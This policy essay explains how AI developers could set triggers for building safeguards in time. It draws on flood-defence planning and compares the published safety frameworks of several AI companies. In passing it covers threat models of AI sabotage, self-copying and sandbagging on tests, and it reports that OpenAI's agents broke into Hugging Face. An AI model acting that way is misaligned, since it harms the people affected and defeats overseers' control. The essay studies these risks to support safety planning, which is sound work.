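In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combine a method descended from Dewar's with one for sequencing measures. Unlike Dewar, they separate signposts from triggers. Their other main concept is the *adaptation tipping point*, the condition in which a measure no longer meets its objective. The date when this happens is the measure's "sell-by date", which varies by scenario.

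For example, the heating-oil firm might need to deliver at least 15 million litres a winter to cover the cost of its new tankers. That figure is the same in every scenario, but deliveries might fall to it in four years if the government bans new boilers, or in eleven if customers leave gradually.

The planner then draws the options as a map like a metro plan. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations where the organisation can change to another measure. In an example from Haasnoot and colleagues, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years. Two of the four alternatives last the full century in every scenario, another lasts about five years, and the fourth fails in only one scenario. The map shows which choices keep other options open. A rough estimate of when each tipping point will occur is enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest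 and 60 at the latest.

Planners adopted this approach partly because forecasts kept changing. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) explains that new Dutch climate scenarios had forced planners to update existing plans. A plan based on conditions is easier to maintain. If engineers know that a dyke works until the sea has risen by 40 centimetres, a new climate scenario changes only the date when they expect that rise. This should appeal to AI developers, whose forecasters revise their dates every few months.

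The evidence for pathways is broader than for assumption-based planning, but it still covers use more than results. The 2013 paper tested the method on a simplified version of a real Dutch water problem and concluded that it was worth further testing and use. For the 2024 review, four researchers analysed 238 papers and found that planners were increasingly using the method in practice, but that it became difficult with many actors and long-term funding was still a problem. They judged whether the method had improved decisions mostly from their own experience and planning documents, and two of them had helped to invent it.

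### How London decides when to rebuild its flood defences

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan is a well-developed example of a pathway in use. It covers the walls along the river and the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that close to keep storm tides out of London. The plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*.

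The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, tracks ten indicators for the Thames Estuary, ranging from sea level and river flows to the number of people and properties on the floodplain (University of Southampton, *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade*, 2021). Sea level has the most direct link to a decision. The agency wrote in its five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), that sea level helps it judge when to raise the flood walls and when to build something major, such as a new barrier.

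As the sea rises, the Barrier also has to close more often. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* warns that frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance, which makes the gates less reliable. Raising the walls upstream would let the agency allow higher tides through and close the gates less often. The agency therefore has to monitor how often the Barrier closes as well as the sea level.

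This mattered in the plan's first full update. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) notes that the sea had risen at about the expected rate, so the Environment Agency kept 2070 as the date for replacing the Barrier. But the Barrier was closing more often, which suggested that the upstream walls might need raising sooner. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brought that deadline forward by 15 years.

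| Work | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide on the Barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option in place | 2070 | 2070 |

The deadline for deciding on the Barrier also moved, from 2050 to 2040, but the date for having the result in place did not, which leaves 30 years for design and construction instead of 20. In *Before the flood*, an article on e-mc2.gr, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke points out that London took 31 years to build the present Barrier after the flood of 1953. She thinks the agency is still waiting too long.

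Construction time sets the trigger. If the sea rises at a steady rate, the rule is:

*trigger = danger level − rate of rise × lead time*

Suppose, for illustration, that the Barrier will be adequate until the sea has risen by another 50 centimetres and that a replacement takes 30 years to build. At 5 millimetres a year, the sea rises 15 centimetres during construction, so the agency has to decide on a replacement by the time the sea has risen 35 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, it has to decide by 20 centimetres. The danger level is the same in both cases, but a faster rise requires a lower trigger.

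The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of lead time, which London's planners have worked to improve. JBA Consulting's *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* describes a detailed study of how long it takes to raise the defences downstream, done so that the agency could schedule the work more accurately. A developer could start by comparing how long its last three security projects took with how long they were scheduled to take.

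The Thames case has limits as a model for AI. The agency has revised a deadline after looking at the evidence, but the largest decision is still years away, so nobody knows whether a government will pay for a new barrier on time. The sea also rises slowly, and Londoners can't stop it. An AI developer, by contrast, trains the models whose abilities it is watching, so it can hold the next one back if a safeguard is late.

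### The rule for a capability that doubles

AI capability has been growing by multiplication. If a model's time horizon doubles every *d* days, then over *L* days it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). For the horizon to reach the danger level just as the safeguard is ready, the developer has to start when the horizon is lower by that same factor:

*trigger = danger level × 2^(−L/d)*

Here *L* is the lead time plus the testing interval, which is the longest gap between consecutive tests. We include the interval because the horizon may pass the trigger the day after a test, and the developer won't find out until the next one.

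If the danger level is 160 hours (four working weeks), a safeguard takes 240 days to build, and the developer tests every 30 days, then *L* is 270 days. If the horizon doubled every 90 days, it would double three times in that period, from 20 hours to 40, then 80, then 160, so the trigger would be 20 hours.

These inputs are illustrative. No study shows that a model becomes dangerous at 160 hours, and a developer would have to take the danger level from its own safety framework. If the true level were 80 hours, the developer would be late by one doubling time, or about three months if progress is fast.

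The doubling times come from published measurements. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon as a measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January with a larger set of tasks, gives three doubling times, depending on the year the trend line starts, and each can represent a trajectory.

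| Trajectory | Trend since | Doubling time | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2024 | 88.6 days | 19 hours |
| Middle | 2023 | 130.8 days | 38 hours |
| Slow | 2019 | 196.5 days | 62 hours |

Even the "slow" horizon, which doubles every 196.5 days, grows 3.6-fold in a year. The three triggers differ by a factor of more than three even though the danger level and the lead time are the same. The starting year therefore matters a great deal, and a developer should fix it before looking at the result. Otherwise, an executive who dislikes a 19-hour trigger could raise it to 62 hours by starting the trend in 2019.

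On these assumptions, the earliest trigger has already passed. The British Government Office for Science put the longest time horizon in February 2026 at about 12 hours on METR's measure. From there, the fast trajectory reaches 19 hours in April 2026, and even the slow one does by the end of June. A developer that adopted this example in late 2026 would have to start building immediately or explain why it was using a later trigger.

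### What a wrong trigger costs

The developer has to choose a trigger without knowing which trajectory it is on. The next table compares the day the safeguard would be ready with the day the horizon reaches 160 hours.

| Trigger | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 hours | On time | 129 days early | 329 days early |
| 38 hours | 87 days late | On time | 136 days early |
| 62 hours | 148 days late | 90 days late | On time |

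In the top-right case, 19 hours is just over three doublings below the danger level of 160 hours. Those doublings take 599 days on the slow trajectory, and the developer needs only 270, so it starts 329 days too soon. In the bottom-left case, 62 hours is 1.37 doublings below the danger level. Those take only 122 days on the fast trajectory, so the developer is 148 days short.

If a safeguard is 148 days late, the developer could end up running a dangerous model without it for five months, or holding the model back until it is ready. Holding the model back is much safer, but it applies only to the developer's own models and may let a rival get ahead. Putting a safeguard in place early costs money and can slow research, for instance if staff have to work under tighter security than they need.

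### Choosing between the triggers

The simplest rule is to use the earliest trigger, 19 hours. The safeguard is then on time in all three cases, and the developer doesn't have to estimate probabilities. Sarma and colleagues support this approach for safety and security, saying policy "should assume the shorter of plausible timelines" because a dangerous capability without safeguards is far worse than premature evaluation work. They also give the counterargument that unlikely catastrophes can justify almost any precaution if nobody considers what the precaution displaces. Adding a faster trajectory would lower the earliest trigger further, so this rule gives a lot of influence to whoever proposes the most extreme case.

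One compromise is to choose the trigger that minimises the largest regret, meaning how much worse it is to be early or late than exactly on time. If a day late is as bad as a day early, the best trigger is about 43 hours, which makes the safeguard 102 days late in the fast case and 102 days early in the slow one. But few people would regard those errors as equally serious. If a day late is ten times as bad, the trigger falls to 24 hours, and the safeguard is 27 days late in the fast case and 269 days early in the slow one. Most of the disagreement about the trigger is therefore about how bad it is to be late, which the company's executives should decide openly.

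A developer that is willing to assign probabilities to the three trajectories should use them to average the losses from acting late or early, rather than the triggers themselves. Averaging the triggers ignores how serious it is to be late. If the trajectories are equally likely, it gives a trigger of 40 hours, which leaves the developer 92 days late in the fast case. Moving the trigger from 38 hours down to 19 saves 87 late days if progress is fast, but adds 129 early days on the middle trajectory and 193 on the slow one. With equal probabilities, the move is worthwhile if a late day is more than 322 ÷ 87, or about 3.7, times as bad as an early day. If a late day is ten times as bad and the middle and slow trajectories are equally likely, the move is worthwhile as long as the fast trajectory has at least a 16% chance.

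Staged triggers often avoid much of the problem. Suppose the 240 days of work consist of 180 days of cheap preparation, such as design and hiring, followed by 60 days of expensive work, such as moving the models to a secure data centre. The developer starts preparing at 19 hours and starts the expensive work at a later trigger, for which *L* is only 60 days plus the 30-day testing interval. On the fast trajectory, that trigger is 79 hours. The safeguard is still ready on time if progress is fast, and if progress is slow, the expensive work finishes 110 days early instead of 329.

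Staging works only if the slow part of the job is also the cheap part, so it wouldn't help if the developer had to sign a large construction contract on the first day. Where the work can be divided this way, staging is better than any single trigger in the table. It resembles London's plan, in which the agency keeps all seven options for the end of the century open until it has to choose.

Shortening *L* also helps. If the developer tested every week instead of every 30 days, its earliest trigger would rise from 19 hours to 23.

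### Waiting to learn the trajectory

A developer could also take a few readings, see how fast the horizon is growing, and then choose the trigger. But each reading has an error, and different trajectories look much alike over a short period.

This example assumes that a reading is typically wrong by half a doubling, so a true horizon of 40 hours often reads as 28 or 57. The developer takes two readings 90 days apart. In that time, the horizon should grow by 1.02 doublings on the fast trajectory and 0.46 on the slow one, a difference of 0.56. Because both readings have errors, the typical error in the measured growth is 0.5 × √2, or 0.71 doublings, which is larger than the difference the developer is trying to detect.

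Suppose the measured growth matches the fast trajectory exactly. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this result is only about 1.4 times as likely on the fast trajectory as on the slow one (e^(0.56² ÷ (2 × 0.71²))). A developer that began with even odds between the two would raise its probability for the fast trajectory to 58%. Extra readings on days 30 and 60 barely change this.

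The developer would have to take two readings about 245 days apart to reach odds of 10 to 1. If it took the first when the horizon was 19 hours and progress was fast, the horizon would be about 130 hours by the second reading, and the developer would have 25 days left to do 240 days of work.

METR's own measurements show a similar delay. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR's original note about a possible speed-up in 2024 was based on only six data points. The original paper appeared in March 2025, and METR published its updated series ten months later, in January 2026. That gap is longer than the nine months assumed here for building and testing.

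The same uncertainty affects the trigger directly. If a reading is half a doubling too low, a developer on the fast trajectory acts 44 days late even though it chose the right trigger. It could allow for this by lowering the trigger from 19 hours to about 14.

Waiting is therefore reasonable only for work that the developer can finish quickly. If the work takes most of a year, the developer has to start before the data can show which trajectory it is on. The readings still help the developer decide whether to begin the expensive stage.

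### When growth isn't exponential

The rule assumes that the doubling time stays constant while the developer builds the safeguard, but it will shorten if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the first doubling after 19 hours takes 88.6 days and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches 160 hours in 218 days instead of 270, and the safeguard is 52 days late. A steady doubling time of 45 days would be more serious, because the horizon would double six times in 270 days. The trigger would then be 160 ÷ 64, or 2.5 hours, which the best models passed in 2025.

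Growth can also slow down. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 110 days, but expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It reasoned that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, had driven the speed-up, and that the boost would fade once this training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. This is plausible, but METR's later assessment of Anthropic found that progress there had accelerated since October 2025, so a developer shouldn't yet use a longer doubling time because of this prediction.

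If progress stalls completely, the doubling time is infinite and the formula gives 160 hours, which is the danger level. The developer would never need the safeguard and would lose whatever it had spent preparing for the other trajectories. Staging also limits that loss, since the developer would stop after the cheap preparation if the horizon never reached 79 hours.

Capability also increases in steps, because a company finishes a new model only every few months. If the developer tests only finished models and completes one every 120 days, its real testing interval is 120 days. *L* then becomes 360 days, and the trigger on the fast trajectory falls to about 10 hours. Testing models partway through training would avoid most of this drop.

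These problems are reasons to recalculate the trigger regularly, as the Environment Agency does with its deadlines. Five years between reviews is far too long for AI, so a developer might recalculate after each new model.

### Should a trigger work automatically?

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans, but they are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a strategic response automatically. In Haasnoot and colleagues' terms, reassessment is only one of several things a trigger can lead to, which also include defending the existing plan and correcting part of it.

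RAND states that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did the primary drafting of the review, while human researchers directed, reviewed, fact-checked and revised it. Tripwires would bind the companies that make these models, among others. This is a further reason to judge the review's argument by the reasons it gives, though it isn't evidence of bias.

The review's historical argument against tripwires is that AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks designed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. This is weak evidence, because the review doesn't say that anyone had promised to act when a model passed a bar exam, so these milestones had no decisions attached to them. If anything, they show what happens when people wait for an impressive result before discussing what it means.

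A stronger reason is that thresholds are hard to specify in advance. In the calculations above, one danger level gives triggers anywhere from 19 to 62 hours, and the danger level is itself a guess. But a developer that leaves the number open will have to choose it later, with less time and a finished model that it wants to release. A rough threshold is good enough for an action that is cheap or easy to reverse, such as starting the design of a safeguard.

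Sarma and colleagues also say that when a model crosses a threshold, people will disagree about what the threshold means. Such disagreement is likely, and it is the main reason to agree on the meaning beforehand.

Their best argument is that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. By the time a model reaches 19 hours, the developer may already have built the safeguard or discovered that the danger comes from a different ability. A rule that still forced it to spend a year's security budget would be foolish. People should make the final decision on expensive commitments and on irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights.

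Such judgement takes time, which the developer must add to *L*. If it replaces an automatic start with 60 days of deliberation, *L* rises from 270 to 330 days and the earliest trigger falls from 19 hours to 12. A developer that wants to deliberate must therefore begin when the evidence is weaker. The review acknowledges that watching for evidence and then updating may be unrealistic if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommends preparing for several scenarios immediately.

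It also makes an exception for security measures, which it argues should depend on what a model can demonstrably do, whether or not anyone has released the model. It notes that the frontier companies' own safety frameworks follow this logic. Its objection to automatic responses is therefore weaker for a company deciding whether to protect a particular model than for broad national strategy.

A workable compromise is to make the reversible steps automatic. When a trigger is met, the developer starts preparations and holds off on any wider use of the model, unless a named executive records a reason not to. The expensive steps wait for a review with a fixed deadline. If the executives have not agreed by the deadline, the hold stays in place, so delay no longer makes release more likely.

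## The thresholds AI developers have published

Frontier developers already publish triggers, mostly as *if-then commitments*. Under such a commitment, if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. A company sets out these commitments in a document called a frontier safety framework. METR proposed the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison written before the 2026 revisions, counted twelve companies with such a framework.

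### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, calls the capability that triggers a commitment a *tripwire capability*. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) connects it to a threat, a test and a safeguard. His best-known example is the ability to help an amateur build a weapon of mass destruction.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Someone without expertise releases a biological weapon |
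| Capability | The model can talk a non-expert through making and releasing one |
| Test | The model guides an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty |
| Safeguard | Users can't easily get this help, and outsiders can't easily steal the model |

Karnofsky wants few tripwires, because each one may require costly safeguards. He looks for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He also considers how society would respond. A model that is good at fraud might not qualify, since banks could improve their fraud detection after the first incidents and before the losses became enormous. His six candidate tripwires cover chemical and biological weapons (one for amateurs and one for state programmes), persuasion, cyber operations by states, the discovery of software flaws, and the automation of AI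 research.

The test in the table is what Karnofsky calls a *limit eval*, the hardest test of an ability that a developer could realistically run. Because it is slow and expensive, developers mostly use easier tests that any model with the ability would have to pass. These can rule a danger out but can't confirm it. For example, a model that can't answer exam questions about pathogens almost certainly can't guide an amateur through the laboratory work, but a model that answers them all might still be unable to do so.

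### Why the commitment seems to need no date

The commitment depends on what a model can do, not on when it is developed. A director who expects dangerous models in 2027 can therefore agree to the same commitment as one who expects them in 2047. METR made this argument in 2023, saying that such policies should appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it is too early to worry. Karnofsky likewise presents them as a way to plan ahead without slowing development unnecessarily.

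The argument works if the developer will wait for the safeguard. A late safeguard then delays the developer and loses it money, but no dangerous model is deployed unprotected. If the developer might go ahead anyway, the safeguard has to be ready when it is needed, so the developer has to know when to start building it.

Two of Karnofsky's criteria still depend on timing. He limits his list to capabilities that might emerge relatively soon, which requires a forecast. He also reserves if-then commitments for safeguards that are hard to put in place, such as strong protection for a model's weights, which may take years of preparation. He argues that easy safeguards don't need a tripwire because a developer can adopt them as soon as the risk looks plausible.

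How long a safety margin lasts also depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's early policy included a margin of sixfold growth in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so that the company would act while its models were still well short of the danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows 9-fold at the baseline pace and 81-fold if progress is twice as fast. If these are yearly figures, sixfold growth takes 298 days at the baseline pace and 149 days at double that pace.

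Models can become more capable between tests, which reduces the safety margin. Anthropic originally tested every three months or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first. In 2024 it extended the three-month interval to six months.

| Days of warning | Baseline pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|
| Full sixfold margin | 298 | 149 |
| Worst case with three-month tests | 207 | 58 |
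| Worst case with six-month tests | 115 | 34 |

The illustrative safeguard that takes 240 days to build would be late in every worst case, even at the baseline pace.

Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in the same 2024 revision. It said on its policy page that its tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the margin, and that its methods couldn't confidently predict one. It also said that its latest tests had finished three days late and that the longer interval would prevent rushed work. Both explanations are reasonable, and a badly measured margin might be worse than none. But after the revision, Anthropic had no number connecting a test result to the time remaining.

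### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 required stricter safeguards for more dangerous ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

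Version 3.0, in February 2026, ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold or only come close, governments had shown little interest in acting, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". The policy adds that if one developer paused alone, it could let companies with weaker protections set the pace, though it says this "has not yet arisen".

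Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold in version 3.4 | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Argue strongly that neither users nor thieves become much more dangerous |
| AI replaces the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments | Make the same case for well-funded teams |
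| AI has the access and ability to commit sabotage with catastrophic effects | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Argue strongly that the AI won't do it |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Log and monitor all critical development work, and research much stronger security | Make the case for state-backed thieves, company insiders and the AI itself |

Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail the tests that decide whether a model has reached a threshold, so the policy doesn't list them. Instead, the company publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months with the evidence, the remaining risk and its reasons for continuing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve the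 report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and its public version omits important information.

Readers get much more of Anthropic's reasoning than they would from a list of thresholds, and the company can take account of dangers that nobody foresaw. But readers can no longer use the policy to work out what a test result requires the company to do. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances that depend on its competitors, and says it may pause in others.

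The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is the part of the policy that comes closest to planning for lead time. It lists goals for safeguards, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the original terms of the goals Anthropic has since finished or changed. In February 2026, Anthropic said it would develop a way to find weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do this. It set a target of 1 January 2027, had "moderate confidence" of meeting it, and finished on 6 October.

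This goal closely resembles one of the safeguards Anthropic plans for its AI-research threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors on 10 November that it had met that threshold. The work was therefore ready 35 days before the announcement, but if Anthropic had only just met its target date, the work would have been ready 52 days after it. Both the target date and the threshold were public, but the published goal doesn't link them.

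Anthropic has since added a rule that depends only on time, not on test results. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although its chief executive recommended 60 to 90 days.

### How Anthropic's thresholds moved

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. The promise was meant to keep the company from reaching a dangerous level before deciding what to measure. Anthropic dropped it in March 2025, two months before activating ASL-3 protections for the first time.

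Anthropic replied that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so defining a whole level at once would add needless complexity. It committed to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The reply is partly convincing, because a model may be close to a weapons threshold and far from an AI-research one, and the March revision did add a higher threshold in each area. But Anthropic could have kept the promise for each ability separately, for example by defining the next weapons threshold before a model reached the current one. Reconsidering thresholds is also a weaker commitment than defining the next one in advance.

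Other revisions have changed what a threshold requires. In 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive independently into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. It had decided that the abilities it originally described didn't justify ASL-3. In May 2025, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the main danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the filters, not from one employee stealing the model.

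Anthropic's explanations are specific, and its published changelog lets outsiders check them. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as the Trust's new power to approve outside reviewers. Still, Anthropic introduced two of the looser terms within about two months of ASL-3 taking effect. At that point a company knows the most about what a safeguard involves, but it also has the strongest commercial reason to require less. Outsiders can't tell from the text which of these influenced the changes more.

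The AI-research threshold has changed most often. In its current form, a company's models reach it if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also reach it if the pace of overall AI progress doubles, AI is plausibly a major cause, and further acceleration is likely. Version 3.4 requires progress to be twice as fast as both the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help.

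Suppose the fastest earlier pace was 15 points a year on a capability index. Easy improvements have since run out, so progress would now be only 8 points a year without AI, but AI doubles that to 16. The company still hasn't reached the threshold, which would take 30 points a year. Anthropic defends this result by arguing that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace may simply continue. That makes sense for predicting how fast models will improve, but it is less useful for deciding how closely to supervise AI systems that do research, since half the progress in this example already depends on them. The policy's separate threshold for sabotage has to cover the danger from those systems.

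### OpenAI's two levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the *High* level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the *Critical* level could open new ones. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

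A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the Critical level for cybersecurity as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Requiring safeguards during development is sensible because a model with that ability is dangerous even before release.

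OpenAI starts with automated tests that it can repeat often, then uses slower expert investigations when the test results warrant them. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of employees, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

The framework has changed since its first version in December 2023, which had four levels and also covered persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 and said it would handle that risk through its other policies. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced another rewrite (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

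By November, OpenAI was describing a process with more checkpoints. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI also uses *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A review at every stage catches some models that a threshold would miss, because it takes place even if no test result has caused concern. OpenAI still has to judge whether the protections are sufficient, so the outcome depends on how demanding its reviewers are.

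### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google published version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. It was still the newest version in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model could increase the risk of severe harm if Google did nothing. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research.

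Version 3.1 of Google's framework adds two *tracked capability levels* for significant but less severe harm. One covers weapons, and the other a model's ability to act stealthily and understand its own situation. Google can respond with lighter measures at these levels, which brings the framework closer to a staged trigger. Version 3.1 also raises the recommended security for the weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds, to protect against insiders and attackers who don't work for a state.

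Google also uses *alert thresholds*, set slightly below the critical levels. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its early-warning tests the core of its risk assessment. Rijo reports that an alert means a model may reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, possibly before the next scheduled assessment. The alert threshold is closer to the trigger rule than any other term in the three companies' frameworks, because it depends on how the pace of progress compares with the time between tests.

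If Google tested every 120 days and the ability in question grew at the same rate as METR's time horizons, the alert would have to be set at 65% of the critical level on the slow trend and 39% on the fast one. An alert "slightly below" the critical level could work on the slow trend but fail on the fast one. Even alerts at 65% and 39% would only give warning before the next test, leaving no time to build anything.

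Google reviews a safety case before releasing a model that reaches a critical level. In 2025, it extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI-research levels. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels and better security but finds the governance section thin and the company too reliant on its own judgement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the new structure, assessing the model against critical and tracked levels for weapons. It also includes independent testing and considers whether the model recognises tests or deliberately does badly on them.

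### Different lines for the same danger

All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they would react to the same trajectory at different times.

| Developer | Threshold based on ability | Threshold based on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 | Models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | Progress doubles |
| OpenAI, 2025, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a mid-career engineer as an assistant | None |
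| OpenAI, 2025, Critical | An AI research scientist is better than any human | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google, 3.1 | Models can fully automate any AI research team's work at about the same cost | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past |

METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic. A company at that level would be just short of Anthropic's threshold for pace, which is a doubling, and far short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is a fivefold increase. It would arguably be past Google's threshold, depending on what "substantially" means. The measurements aren't fully comparable, since each company uses its own baseline. But the choice between a doubling and a fivefold increase matters more than any likely error in the baseline, and the published frameworks contain little explanation of why a company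 chose one over the other.

OpenAI calls its ability test a leading indicator and its pace test a lagging one. A company can only measure faster progress after the research has happened, so a threshold based on past pace may be crossed too late for the models that caused the speedup. Anthropic avoids some of this delay by also counting a doubling that it expects, but the threshold then depends on the company's forecast of its own progress. As Zinner notes, Anthropic's November announcement relied on forecasts about future models, and outsiders haven't seen enough of those forecasts to judge the announcement.

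Meta and xAI have used different kinds of thresholds. Meta's 2025 framework started from catastrophic outcomes and considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to bring one about. Meta would withhold a high-risk model from release and stop developing a critical-risk one. xAI's framework of August 2025 included numerical limits. For example, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 prohibited questions about biology and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Numerical limits have the advantage that outsiders can check them, but it is less clear why a model that lies almost half the time should pass.

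### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a *risk threshold* sets how much expected harm is acceptable, usually as a probability and a severity. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long used risk thresholds.

Suppose a developer accepts at most a 1-in-10,000 chance a year that its model contributes to a deadly biological attack. It estimates that 2,000 people a year will ask the model for help with such an attack, that its filters will stop 99.9% of them, and that each person who gets through has a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding. Two people a year would get through, so the yearly risk would be about 1 in 500, or 20 times the limit. To meet the limit, the filters would have to stop 99.995%. The developer couldn't calculate the yearly risk from a capability threshold alone, because the threshold doesn't include the number of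 attackers or the strength of the safeguards.

The weakness is that nobody can measure the 1-in-1,000 chance reliably. If the true figure were 1 in 100,000, the existing filters would already be good enough. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) considers this problem and recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. This seems the best available compromise, because a company has to state how much risk it accepts but a disputed estimate doesn't decide a release by itself.

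*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes pairing each *key risk indicator*, which measures danger, with a *key control indicator*, which measures the safeguard. For instance, once novices can complete 30% of a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's help, skilled testers should need at least 50 hours to get past its filters. At 60%, they should need 500 hours.

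This pairing suits scenario planning because a developer can project both indicators. If the filters will take nine months to reach 500 hours, they will be four months late on the fast trajectory, where novices reach 60% in five months, and three months early on a slower one, where novices take a year. A framework that lists only the required safeguard wouldn't show this difference.

### What the law requires

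Governments have started to require these frameworks. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Codes of Practice as examples. Only some of them require developers to look ahead.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and what safeguards they apply. The thresholds may have several tiers. Developers must also assess risks from internal use and send summaries to the state. The law lets each company set the level of its thresholds and doesn't require a forecast of when a model will reach them. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to follow SB 53 closely and doesn't require forecasts either.

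The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further and normally requires signatories to define measurable capability tiers for each of the main severe risks, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. This is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in 2025, but the tiers are set separately for each risk, which answers the company's objection that abilities don't arrive in groups. The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

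Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this duty.

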